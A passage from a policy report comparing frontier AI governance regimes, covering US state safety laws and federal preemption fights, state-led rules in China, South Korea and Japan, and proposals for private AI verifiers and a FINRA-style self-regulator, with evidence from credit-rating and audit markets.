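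It is also unclear who will do the work. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors regulation, argues that no independent market for this kind of assurance exists yet, so the government should provide it at first. CSIS worries that duties and possible penalties could discourage small evaluators from entering the market. The Illinois act's main penalties apply only to large developers, which should reduce that risk. The September 2026 White House accord on outside auditors may also help the market develop before 2028.

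### Nine frameworks compared

CSIS compared the provisions of nine texts as they stood in June 2026. Six were state bills: SB 1047, the three that became law, and pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The others were the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, the Seoul commitments and a transparency framework that Anthropic proposed to legislators.

Four duties recur throughout: write a safety framework, publish it at least in part, assess the model's risks and reduce them. The texts mainly disagree about whom and what to regulate:

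| Point of divergence | US state bills | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers, plus outside evaluators in Illinois and Michigan; SB 1047 would have added computing providers | Model providers, with light duties for companies that fine-tune models |
| Which models | Usually above 10²⁶ operations, with a revenue or cost test | Above 10²⁵, and the Commission can add smaller ones |
| Which risks | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes, usually loss of control | Also risks to society, such as large-scale manipulation |
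| How much harm | Mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | Also disrupted infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental damage |

On incident deadlines, CSIS groups Illinois with California's 15 days, but the enacted Illinois text requires a report within 72 hours.

The difference between the two thresholds could matter in practice. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above the American threshold and about 15 more that were above only the EU's. These are estimates, and the number above 10²⁶ may well be higher because developers rarely publish how much computing power they used. This uncertainty is a problem for a law whose scope depends on a number only the developer knows.

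The agreement on four duties makes a federal law easier to draft, but it is weak evidence that the duties work. Many of the same companies, academics and advocates took part in writing the nine texts, according to CSIS, so the texts are not independent judgments. Rishi Bommasani, for example, co-wrote the California report and was a vice-chair for the EU code. CSIS also suggests that SB 53's final text had a "lock-in effect", after which the New York and Massachusetts bills quickly moved toward it. Provisions that companies strongly opposed, such as a full shutdown or a ban on risky releases, were dropped. CSIS describes what remains as the minimum that stakeholders could agree on.

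### California's first year

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the core of all three laws. Only California has any experience of enforcing its law, SB 53, which had been in force for just 11 months by December 2026. The public does not know how many incidents companies have reported, because SB 53 keeps individual reports confidential and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish anonymized totals until 1 January 2027. New York's first summary is due a year later, and Illinois's a year after that.

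Singer and colleagues treat basic questions about SB 53 as open, including which companies it should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They conclude that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. Every year from January 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions after considering the views of academics, companies and open-source developers. The legislature would have to pass any change.

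The agencies need staff and money to use what they receive. New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of administering the law. SB 53 has no such fee, so carrying it out depends on the state budget, the same weakness that left many chemical emergency committees inactive. California has at least hired some expertise, as one of the people who wrote the Carnegie study has since joined its Office of Emergency Services. Another has joined Anthropic, and one of the study's advisers has joined OpenAI. Few people understand both frontier models and the law, and the companies that states regulate are competing to hire them.

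### Paperwork and secrecy

Critics who want more regulation object that SB 53 requires developers to produce documents but doesn't require anyone to check them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom's verdict that the law "does a little, not enough".

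Supporters can reply that false statements are now punishable, that safety staff are protected if they expose one, and that journalists and researchers can compare a company's conduct with its published framework. This improves on the White House commitments, which nobody had a duty to monitor. But the critics are right about California, whose "trust but verify" approach has so far relied mostly on trust. The state can punish a false risk assessment, but SB 53 gives it no power to test the model to check the assessment.

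Companies worry that disclosure will reveal trade secrets or help attackers, and the laws largely address this concern. Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as is safe, and keep the full version for five years. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. The Illinois act is also meant to exempt employees' reports, but it cites the wrong section, so their confidentiality might be open to dispute.

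The greater risk is probably that too little information reaches people who could use it. California may pass incident reports to the governor, legislators, state agencies and the federal government, but the law does not provide a way to warn a hospital or power company that runs the model involved. Those operators may learn of a problem only from an annual summary that does not name the model. States could issue anonymized alerts, as NASA does for aviation, without exposing a company's secrets.

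### The patchwork argument and the federal override

The Trump administration's main objection to state AI laws is that companies, especially startups, cannot be expected to follow 50 different sets of rules, according to UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. Londono (2026) similarly argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that a federal AI law should replace state rules, because experience with other digital technologies shows that differing state rules are costly and confusing.

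This objection is weaker than it sounds for frontier models, because the laws share most of their definitions word for word and the revenue threshold spares startups from the heaviest duties. All three states can also let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's if it is at least as strict, though Illinois will do so only if the federal rule also requires comparable audits. In *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026), the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, also sees growing agreement in state AI laws.

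The laws still differ enough to create some extra work. From January 2027, one serious incident could require reports to three states under two deadlines, and New York's office can add requirements that the others lack. The burden seems modest for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but it would grow if 20 more states each made their own changes. Lawmakers in California and Illinois evidently share some of this concern, since both states bar their own cities and counties from regulating the same risks.

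Washington has tried several ways to override the states:

- **A moratorium.** In 2025 Congress considered banning state AI laws for ten years as part of a large budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. House Republicans then considered adding one to the annual defense bill but pulled back, according to DC Journal's *AI Regulatory Governance in 2026*.
- **Lawsuits and funding.** In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to restrict federal funds for states with "onerous" ones.
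- **A federal replacement.** In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override state laws. A bipartisan discussion draft in June proposed suspending state laws on AI development for three years.

States have kept passing AI laws despite federal pressure. Hochul signed the RAISE Act soon after the executive order, and Illinois passed its audit requirement despite a threat from Trump. The Illinois bill's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent" (Fortune, 2026). Many Illinois Republicans voted for the bill, so the dispute is not strictly partisan.

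The effect of a federal override would depend largely on what replaced the state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts a narrow override only in exchange for a strong federal framework. Without one, an override could remove the duty to report incidents before the Illinois and New York rules had produced many reports. CSIS argues that Congress should build on the state laws, which have already tested what companies and legislators will accept.

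Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws by early December 2026. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees support for heavier regulation among members of the Congress elected in November, but notes that any bill would have to survive a veto from a president who wants light regulation. Neither side can easily get what it wants alone, which Ansell and Gash would consider promising for a deal. Meanwhile, developers have to prepare for the New York and Illinois laws, which take effect on 1 January 2027.

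## Government-led coordination in China, South Korea and Japan

In China, South Korea and Japan, the national government decides who takes part in governing AI and what each party has to do. Companies and academics contribute expertise, mostly on terms the government sets. The three governments differ widely in how much legal force they give these arrangements.

### China: many participants under state leadership

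Chinese law often treats governance as a task for several "subjects", meaning parties with their own rights and duties. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, for example, calls on government, companies, social organizations and the public to protect personal data together. In *China shaping AI governance mechanism* (2025), Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University applies the idea to AI and describes a model in which governments, scientists and industry manage risks together. This differs from Ansell and Gash's definition of collaborative governance because participants who share the work do not necessarily take part in the decisions.

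A few months after ChatGPT appeared, the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that it would work toward a draft AI law, according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023). In August 2023 a team led from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law that proposed a national AI office to coordinate the ministries. Providers would have had to get a permit for high-risk AI on a "negative list" but only register other AI. A second group of scholars, led by Zhang Linghan, published a draft in March 2024 with extra duties for "critical" AI. Neither draft has legal force, and the Korean law professor Sangchul Park called adoption of the second improbable in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026).

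China's legislature had not passed a comprehensive AI law by early December 2026. In October 2025 it added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, which commits the state to improving ethical rules and monitoring risks but gives developers no specific duties. In March 2026 its chairman promised more research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). In May 2026 the State Council used its agenda to call for faster work on "comprehensive" AI legislation, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). This does not necessarily mean a single statute, and the legal publisher Chambers describes a move away from one.

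Other bills have gone ahead. In August the legislature reviewed a chapter on autonomous vehicles in a draft road safety law, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). On 6 November it ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to People's Daily Online's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

China's binding AI rules come mainly from the Cyberspace Administration, its internet regulator, acting with other agencies. Park lists four:

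| In force since | Subject | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Recommendation algorithms | Register influential algorithms and let users turn off personalized recommendations |
| January 2023 | Deepfakes and other synthetic media | Label the content and verify users' identities |
| August 2023 | Generative AI services for the public | Pass a security assessment and register if the service could sway public opinion |
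| September 2025 | Labels on AI-generated content | Add visible labels and hidden metadata |

The state's labeling rules divide the work among companies and users. AI providers attach the labels, online platforms check the metadata and flag suspected AI content, app stores ask developers about their labeling, and users must declare AI-generated content that they post.

These rules deal mostly with content and public services. The 2023 measures exempt models that a developer does not offer to the public in China, so unlike American state laws, they would not cover a dangerous model that a company used only internally.

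China addresses the most severe risks mainly through a non-binding document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024. It has separate guidelines for developers, service providers, users in important sectors and the general public, and recommends sharing information about threats. The second version, from September 2025, added a principle of preventing loss of control and a method for grading risks. It also discusses the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

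The industry's safety commitments are also voluntary. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed commitments organized by an industry alliance with close ties to a state research institute. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous flaws and be more open about their safety practices. The commitments resemble those American companies made at the White House. But the Chinese companies also need government approval to launch public services, which presumably makes it harder for them to ignore promises the government supports.

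### South Korea: a presidential council and a ministry

South Korea's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024, took effect on 22 January 2026 and combines support for the AI industry with rules for companies. The coordinating body is the Presidential Council on National AI Strategy. The president chairs it, and most members must come from the private sector, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. Its predecessor, launched in 2024, had up to 45 members, including ten ministers (The Asia Business Daily's *Steering AI Policy Direction*). An amendment in January 2026 gave the body its present name and expanded its membership and mandate (DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*). The president appoints the outside members for their expertise, so interest groups do not choose their own representatives.

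The Act gives businesses four main kinds of duties:

- **Transparency.** They must tell users when a product relies on generative or "high-impact" AI, and label AI-generated output.
- **High-impact AI.** In areas such as energy, medical devices, hiring and loans, they must manage risks, explain results, protect users, provide human oversight and keep records. The council can add further requirements.
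- **Frontier safety.** For systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations that also meet two tests of sophistication and risk, they must assess and reduce risks, monitor safety incidents and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.
- **Local representation.** Foreign companies above certain revenue or user thresholds must appoint a representative in Korea.

No Korean model had reached the frontier threshold when Park wrote in spring 2026, so the duty applied only to a few American models. The Act also provides for an AI Safety Institute, which worked on the guideline explaining this duty. The ministry, not the institute, has the power to investigate.

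The ministry can inspect a company, demand data and order it to stop a violation, as Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* explains. The maximum fine, even for disobeying a corrective order, is 30 million won (about $20,000), one-fiftieth of California's maximum for a single violation of its frontier AI law. A large developer could therefore afford to disobey if the fine were all it risked. For the first year, the ministry is investigating only serious cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights abuses.

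In February 2026, the council finalized its AI Action Plan, which found that the regulatory provisions in the law underpinning the council "lack clarity, equity, enforceability, and international consistency" and told the ministry to work on amendments.

Park uses the example of a hiring tool to illustrate one of the problems. One company develops the tool, another resells it, and an employer uses it to screen an applicant. The EU's AI Act gives the employer duties and protects the applicant. The Korean ministry's guidelines instead classify the employer as a "user", because the ministry wanted to spare ordinary businesses from regulation. As a result, the developer and reseller have to protect the employer, while the applicant gets little protection. Park compares this to an environmental law that protects only the people who buy a polluting product. He is not a neutral source, since he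 belongs to one of the council's divisions and led the drafting of a proposal that served as a prototype for this part of its plan, but his example follows from the ministry's published definitions.

The government has since added to the framework but has not settled this problem. Under amendments that took effect in July 2026, public bodies are to consider AI products first when making purchases (Edaily, 2026, *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는*). In August the government announced national ethics principles, which experts criticized for lacking legal force and specific standards (Lee, 2026, *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*). In November the lawyer Kang Ji-won argued that it was still unclear who had which duties, and that people harmed by an AI agent lacked an adequate procedure for seeking compensation (Kim, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

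### Japan: a duty to cooperate, with no penalty

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. The act set up an AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister leads. Its members are all cabinet ministers, although a panel of experts advises them.

The Act requires businesses to cooperate with the government's AI measures but contains no fines. The government can look into cases in which AI has violated people's rights, and then give companies guidance and advice. Japan's AI Safety Institute, which is older than the Act, publishes guides to testing AI systems but cannot compel a developer to hand over a model.

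The headquarters first met in September 2025. By the end of the year it had issued guidelines on the responsible development and use of AI, and the cabinet had adopted Japan's first national AI plan. In January 2026, the Cabinet Office asked the social media company X to stop its chatbot Grok from producing sexualized images of real people. The minister in charge said the government would consider legal measures if nothing improved. X restricted the feature that month under pressure from several governments, so it is hard to tell how much Japan's request contributed.

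### Who decides, refuses, sees and appeals

| | China | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the agenda? | The State Council and its agencies, especially the Cyberspace Administration | The presidential council and the science ministry | The prime minister and cabinet |
| Who may refuse? | Companies can formally decline the safety framework and industry commitments, but not the rules for public services | Companies can skip an impact assessment, but not the binding duties | Any business, without a fine under the Act |
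| Who sees the information? | Regulators see security assessments; the public sees lists of registered services | The ministry receives frontier safety results; the Act does not require it to publish them | The government sees what companies choose to give it |
| Who can appeal? | Companies can challenge penalties in court, and users can complain to regulators | Companies can challenge orders in court; other people affected by AI have no clear procedure under the Act | The Act creates no orders to appeal; people who are harmed must use other laws |

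Employees, civil society groups and outside researchers have no guaranteed access to safety information in any of the three countries. A Korean council member from a company or university may influence national strategy without seeing a frontier developer's test results, because under the Act those results go to the ministry.

### Speed and clear command

China provides the best evidence that government-led coordination can be fast. Regulators published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023 and had the final version in force by mid-August, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. The EU took more than three years to bring its AI Act from proposal into force. China also requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours. This rule is not specific to AI, but its deadline is much shorter than the 72 hours that New York and Illinois will allow for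 most frontier AI incidents.

Legislation has been slower. South Korea's Act took more than four years, even though Park thinks speed was the ministry's overriding goal. An earlier version lapsed in 2024 after opposition from civil society groups and the National Human Rights Commission. China's cabinet has been planning an AI law since 2023. Japan's bill passed in about three months, but it required little of companies. These governments therefore seem to move quickly when they issue rules without a new statute, or write a statute that few people have reason to oppose.

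Central leadership also helps bring ministries together. Seven Chinese agencies jointly issued the generative AI rules, and the Korean council and Japanese headquarters each put the relevant ministers in one body. But the Korean case is weak evidence that central leadership makes clear who is in charge. The council first published its criticisms in draft in December 2025, and almost a year later Kang was still objecting that nobody could tell who had which duties. Meanwhile, the communications regulator has claimed in guidance that telecommunications law also covers AI services.

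### Scrutiny, critics and penalties

A government that brings other groups together also has its own interests. Park argues that the Korean ministry chose a broad law partly to gain authority over a technology that other agencies wanted to regulate, though he acknowledges that the ministry was also under public pressure to act quickly.

Independent checks are also weak. Korea's Act encourages outside certification but does not require it, and a trade group representing Microsoft and OpenAI, among others, asked the ministry to keep it voluntary. In China, Sun and Yusufu (2026), in *Global Legislative Developments in AI Governance*, recommend independent certification bodies to test systems for bias. They are sympathetic to the Chinese model, supporting preventive regulation and praising China's registration and security assessments.

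Critics have far more room to challenge the government in South Korea than in China. Civil society groups and the Human Rights Commission got lawmakers to remove a principle of allowing AI first and regulating it later. The groups did not get the bans they wanted on certain AI practices, and in January 2026 they said the Act ignored citizens' safety and rights. Companies can also challenge regulators in court, and in 2023 the Supreme Court canceled sanctions that a communications regulator had imposed on Facebook. These successes came through parliament and the courts, not through a seat on the presidential council. In China, scholars can publish their own draft laws, but independent advocacy groups have little room to operate, and no opposition party or independent court can force the government to respond.

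A government can lead the process and still impose large fines, so light penalties are a separate choice. Some experts think South Korea's Act is already too strict. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, warned that the Act's broad definitions and "blunt regulatory triggers" could hold back innovation. For frontier developers, the more likely problem in South Korea and Japan is that the consequences of ignoring the government are too mild. Both governments may be relying on companies wanting to stay on good terms with them, which gives them the least influence over foreign developers that do little business there.

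## Private verifiers and industry self-regulators

A government without the staff to inspect frontier models can hand part of the job to a private body. American lawmakers and officials have considered two ways of doing this. One is a regulatory market, in which licensed organizations compete to check developers. The other is a self-regulatory organization, an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members under government supervision.

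### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, set out the first idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). It has four steps:

1. The government sets the outcomes it wants but leaves the methods open. In banking, for example, it could set a minimum level of access to credit for consumers.
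2. It licenses several private regulators, which can be companies or non-profits, if they show that their approach achieves those outcomes.
3. Every company in the industry must buy oversight from one of them, but can choose which one and can switch.
4. The government tests the private regulators' results and can suspend, restrict or revoke a license.

The private regulators should compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because they must all achieve the same outcomes to keep their licenses. This model is attractive for AI because specialist firms might invent better tests faster than a government agency could.

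Governments would struggle to measure how well private verifiers prevent catastrophes, because catastrophes are rare. Suppose a model checked by a strict verifier has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and one checked by a lenient verifier has a 1% chance. If each verifier oversees ten models for a year, the strict one has about a 99% chance of a clean record and the lenient one still has about a 90% chance. A clean record is therefore almost no evidence of which verifier is better. The government would have to rely on indirect measures, such as how often testers get past a model's safeguards, and companies could learn to do well on those without becoming much safer.

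### Will verifiers compete by being lenient?

*Both eyes open* (2023) studies how a government should reward private regulators. It models a population of regulators and a population of AI companies, and within each, strategies that earn more become more common. The model assumes a single government that can force every company deploying advanced AI to use a regulator.

The paper warns against paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behavior. Companies adapt to how closely a regulator looks, so a thorough regulator finds little to catch and earns little. The paper instead recommends rewarding regulators by default and withholding the reward if the government finds that they missed something they should have caught.

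A much simpler example with invented numbers shows why. A thorough check costs a verifier 1 more than a cursory one. Companies behave safely under thorough checks and unsafely under cursory ones. If the government pays only for catching violations, the thorough verifier catches nothing and loses 1, while the cursory one loses nothing. The government could instead pay every verifier 3 and take the payment back if it discovers a missed violation. If it discovers half of missed violations, the thorough verifier earns 3 − 1 = 2 and the cursory one earns 1.5 on average. If it discovers only a quarter, the cursory verifier earns 2.25 on average, more than the thorough one.

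Fees from clients make the problem harder, because a verifier can attract more business by being lenient. If losing its license would cost the verifier five times what it gains from leniency, leniency is profitable as long as the chance of losing the license is below one in five. To catch leniency often enough to deter it, the government must be able to check at least some models itself, although one reason to delegate was that it couldn't.

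Credit-rating agencies show that competition can lower quality in practice. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examines Fitch's growth as a third large agency alongside Moody's and Standard & Poor's. As Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting defaults. Regulators did not hold the agencies to a common outcome, which Hadfield and Clark's proposal would require, so this is evidence against a weakly supervised market more than against their full design.

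### SB 813: from immunity to evidence

State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced California's SB 813 in February 2025. It kept the private regulators but made using them optional, so it had to give developers an incentive to participate.

Under the original bill, the attorney general would have designated private verifiers after assessing their staff, methods and independence from the AI industry. Each applicant would have submitted a plan for auditing models and handling risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The attorney general could not have modified the plan. If a certified model then injured someone or damaged property, certification would have been a complete defense unless the misconduct was intentional.

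The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described a hypothetical case in which a fleet operator notices serious safety faults in a certified self-driving system but sends the cars out anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The victim's family could sue neither the operator nor the developer. The analysis also warned that verifiers competing for clients would have a reason to lower their standards.

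Consumer lawyers opposed the bill because of the immunity. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet opposed it for other reasons, including that they feared verifiers would leave out industry's views. The sponsor, a non-profit called Fathom, estimated that only a handful of organizations could qualify as verifiers and counted itself among them. Fathom says philanthropists fund it and it takes no corporate donations. This removes one conflict of interest, but Fathom was still asking for a law that would create a role it hoped to fill.

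McNerney agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which a plaintiff could overcome with evidence. The bill still stalled in the Senate's appropriations committee in May 2025. That October, Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom was planning a new version with a different kind of legal protection, as well as bills in other states.

The June 2026 version of SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission to write safety standards, with seats for AI businesses, academia, civil society and workers. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to judge AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field. The final text dropped the commission and gave its work to the state's Government Operations Agency. The agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing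 AI companies, but it makes the decisions itself. In Ansell and Gash's terms, the bill moved from collaborative governance toward consultation.

The Assembly passed the final version by 67 votes to 6, as LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records, and Governor Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to set up the approval process. Applicants must show their qualifications and explain the metrics and methods they would use. The agency must also write procedures for suspending verifiers for reasons including conflicts of interest, false statements and cybersecurity lapses.

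Developers do not have to hire a verifier. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This gives developers little incentive to hire one, and California's consumer lawyers argued in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company followed good safety standards.

A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits that check whether an AI system has the controls it needs to comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The state can investigate misconduct and remove an auditor from the registry.

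California has thus started to organize AI auditing as a profession before creating much demand for it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists four bills, including SB 53, that lost their audit requirements in the legislature. Opponents of AB 1405 had said auditors first needed common standards and professional accountability. This argument has some merit, but auditors also need clients in order to gain experience, and a voluntary system with little legal benefit may not attract many. CIO Dive reported that OpenAI called the two laws a step in the right direction but said it would prefer a federal requirement.

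### The other state bills

| Bill | Who approves verifiers | What verification earns a developer | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, original | Attorney general | Immunity, later reduced to a presumption of due care | Stalled in May 2025 |
| California SB 813, final | Government Operations Agency | An audit counts as relevant evidence | Signed in September 2026 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Department of Consumer Protection | Evidence it can use in some private lawsuits | Pilot runs from October 2027 to March 2031 |
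| Ohio HB 628 | Attorney general | A strong presumption against liability | In a House committee as of May 2026 |
| Virginia HB 797 | A state technology agency, as introduced | Nothing under the final text | Became a study |

Connecticut's pilot allows up to five verifiers. The Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026) announced the first version, which was part of a wider technology law. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) then replaced it with similar text. Applicants must name the harms they want to prevent, define an acceptable level of each risk and propose ways to measure it. The verifier therefore drafts the target and the state approves it, which reverses part of Hadfield and Clark's design.

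A Connecticut developer can use its verification only in private lawsuits over injury or property damage, not against the attorney general, and only for the risks that the state approved the verifier to check. A developer that was reckless, misled the verifier or ignored a required correction loses this benefit. The state can revoke a verifier's approval if a verified model causes the harm that the program was supposed to prevent and the harm exposes a serious flaw in the verifier's methods. An evaluation is due by the end of 2028, only 15 months after the pilot starts, which may be too early to learn much about rare harms.

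Ohio's bill would protect developers far more. *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* (Maisva, 2026) explains that an injured person could overcome the presumption only by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that the developer committed misconduct and that it caused the injury. The listed misconduct includes recklessness, misleading the verifier and ignoring its corrections, but not ordinary negligence. A developer could therefore escape liability for carelessness that the verifier had not thought to ask about. The verifier could also change its methods as soon as it notified the attorney general, who would have six months to reject the change.

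The original version of Virginia's bill would have created a state license for verifiers, according to VPAP's *Va. Information Tech. Agency; artificial intelligence, independent verification organizations* (2026). The enacted version only provides for a legislative commission to study the idea and report by 1 November 2026.

Strong liability protection for verified developers may leave people injured by a verified model without compensation, and it gives developers less reason to look for problems after passing the check. But if the protection is weak, the least careful developers can decline to be verified. Hadfield and Clark's proposal avoids this trade-off by making oversight compulsory. So does a bipartisan federal discussion draft from June 2026, which would require large developers to hire a verifier licensed by CAISI.

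### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the usual American model for a self-regulatory organization. It is a private non-profit that oversees more than 3,000 securities firms and over 600,000 of their employees. Its legal basis is the Maloney Act of 1938, which let associations of securities dealers register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and police their members. FINRA's predecessor registered in 1939, and FINRA took its present form in 2007.

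FINRA membership is compulsory in practice. Since 1983, federal law has required nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only one for ordinary securities firms. Members fund it through fees based on their revenue, staff and trading. Its board has more public representatives than industry representatives.

FINRA's staff can demand documents and testimony from any member. If they bring a disciplinary case, a panel decides it, normally made up of a professional hearing officer and two people from the industry. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and expulsion usually puts the firm out of business.

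FINRA regulates firms under strong SEC supervision, a form of co-regulation. Most changes to FINRA's rules need SEC approval, usually after public comment. The SEC can also amend the rules itself, inspect FINRA, overturn its penalties and take direct action against a firm.

Self-regulation does not always work. Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, had served on the board of FINRA's predecessor, and his firm was a member for decades. FINRA and the SEC failed to uncover the fraud before Madoff confessed in 2008. FINRA's powers covered his brokerage but not the investment-advice business where the fraud took place. Even so, a 2009 review for FINRA's board found that its examiners had missed opportunities.

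### A FINRA for frontier AI

In October 2026, the White House launched the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, to carry out its September accord with six developers. Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). He knows this model well from chairing the SEC from 2017 to 2020.

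An AI self-regulator that had only the executive branch's permission to operate would be much weaker than FINRA. FINRA's threat of expulsion matters because a statute keeps non-members out of the market. Without a similar statute for AI, a developer could leave when a rule became expensive, as it can leave the Frontier Model Forum. To match FINRA's power, Congress would have to make membership a condition of training or releasing a frontier model and give a public agency the power to approve the rules and review the penalties.

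Even with a statute, an AI version of FINRA would have far fewer members. If six developers shared the costs equally, each would supply about 17% of the budget, so staff might hesitate to discipline one for fear of losing its funding. FINRA can usually find industry panelists from firms with little at stake, but panelists from AI developers would be judging a direct competitor. They could be too harsh, or too lenient in the hope of similar treatment later.

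The supervisor would also be weaker. The SEC has thousands of staff and decades of experience, whereas CAISI is small and new. Nuclear power is a closer comparison in size, but its industry body was backed by a regulator that could shut down a plant.

Constitutional law also limits how fast a private regulator can act. In November 2024, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC reviewed the decision. An AI organization with similar powers might therefore need a government official to approve an urgent order that would effectively put a developer out of business.

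### Who pays and who chooses the auditor

In both designs, the quality of the checks depends on the checkers' independence. California's SB 813 lets verifiers charge the companies they assess at market rates, provided that the payment does not depend on the result. This bars companies from paying for a favorable result but, as with Illinois's audits, the verifier may still have an incentive to be lenient so that it is hired again.

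Bond ratings provide unusually clear evidence about who should pay a private verifier. In 1970, Moody's started charging companies for rating their bonds, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher on average until Standard & Poor's also began charging the companies, and then the difference disappeared.

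*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The two-year trial, run with the state regulator, covered 473 plants. In one group, the plants hired their own auditors as usual. In the other, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. In the second year it also paid them for accuracy. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

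The trial changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Rechecking a smokestack reading is much easier than checking a judgment that a model is unlikely to escape control. But the results are strong evidence that the usual arrangement can produce bad audits and that a government can improve audits without doing them itself.

The United States took a less drastic approach to financial auditing. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit, made independent directors responsible for choosing the auditor, and created a public body to inspect audit firms. Audited companies still pay their auditors. In 2023 the inspectors found that auditors had failed to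 gather enough evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed. The overall rate is probably lower, because the inspectors pick many audits that look risky.

### Access and publication

An independent auditor who can only send questions to a finished model may miss dangerous abilities that appear after further training or with the safeguards removed. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors should also be able to examine and modify a model's internals and read documents about how the company built and tested it. This access increases the risk of leaks, which companies can reduce by having auditors work on their premises.

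In June 2026, Anthropic proposed fairly generous terms for outside evaluators, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Developers would have to engage an evaluator with no financial interest in them and give it the unredacted risk report, access to their most capable models and reasonable answers to its questions. The evaluator would then publish a review stating whether the evidence was adequate, whether the redactions were appropriate and whether it disagreed with the developer's main conclusions. It could not reveal confidential details such as a model's size or architecture, but could otherwise publish its concerns, including about the developer's conduct during the review.

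The right to publish is especially valuable because it makes it harder for a company to hide a bad result. California's SB 813 only requires verifiers to report each year on their methods, governance and funding, not on what they found in any particular model. Ohio's bill would require a list of verified models and combined results. The federal discussion draft would send audit results to CAISI, which could refer problems to the attorney general, and the public would get periodic summaries. A confidential report to a regulator with enforcement powers is probably better for details that could help an attacker, but it relies on the regulator to act.

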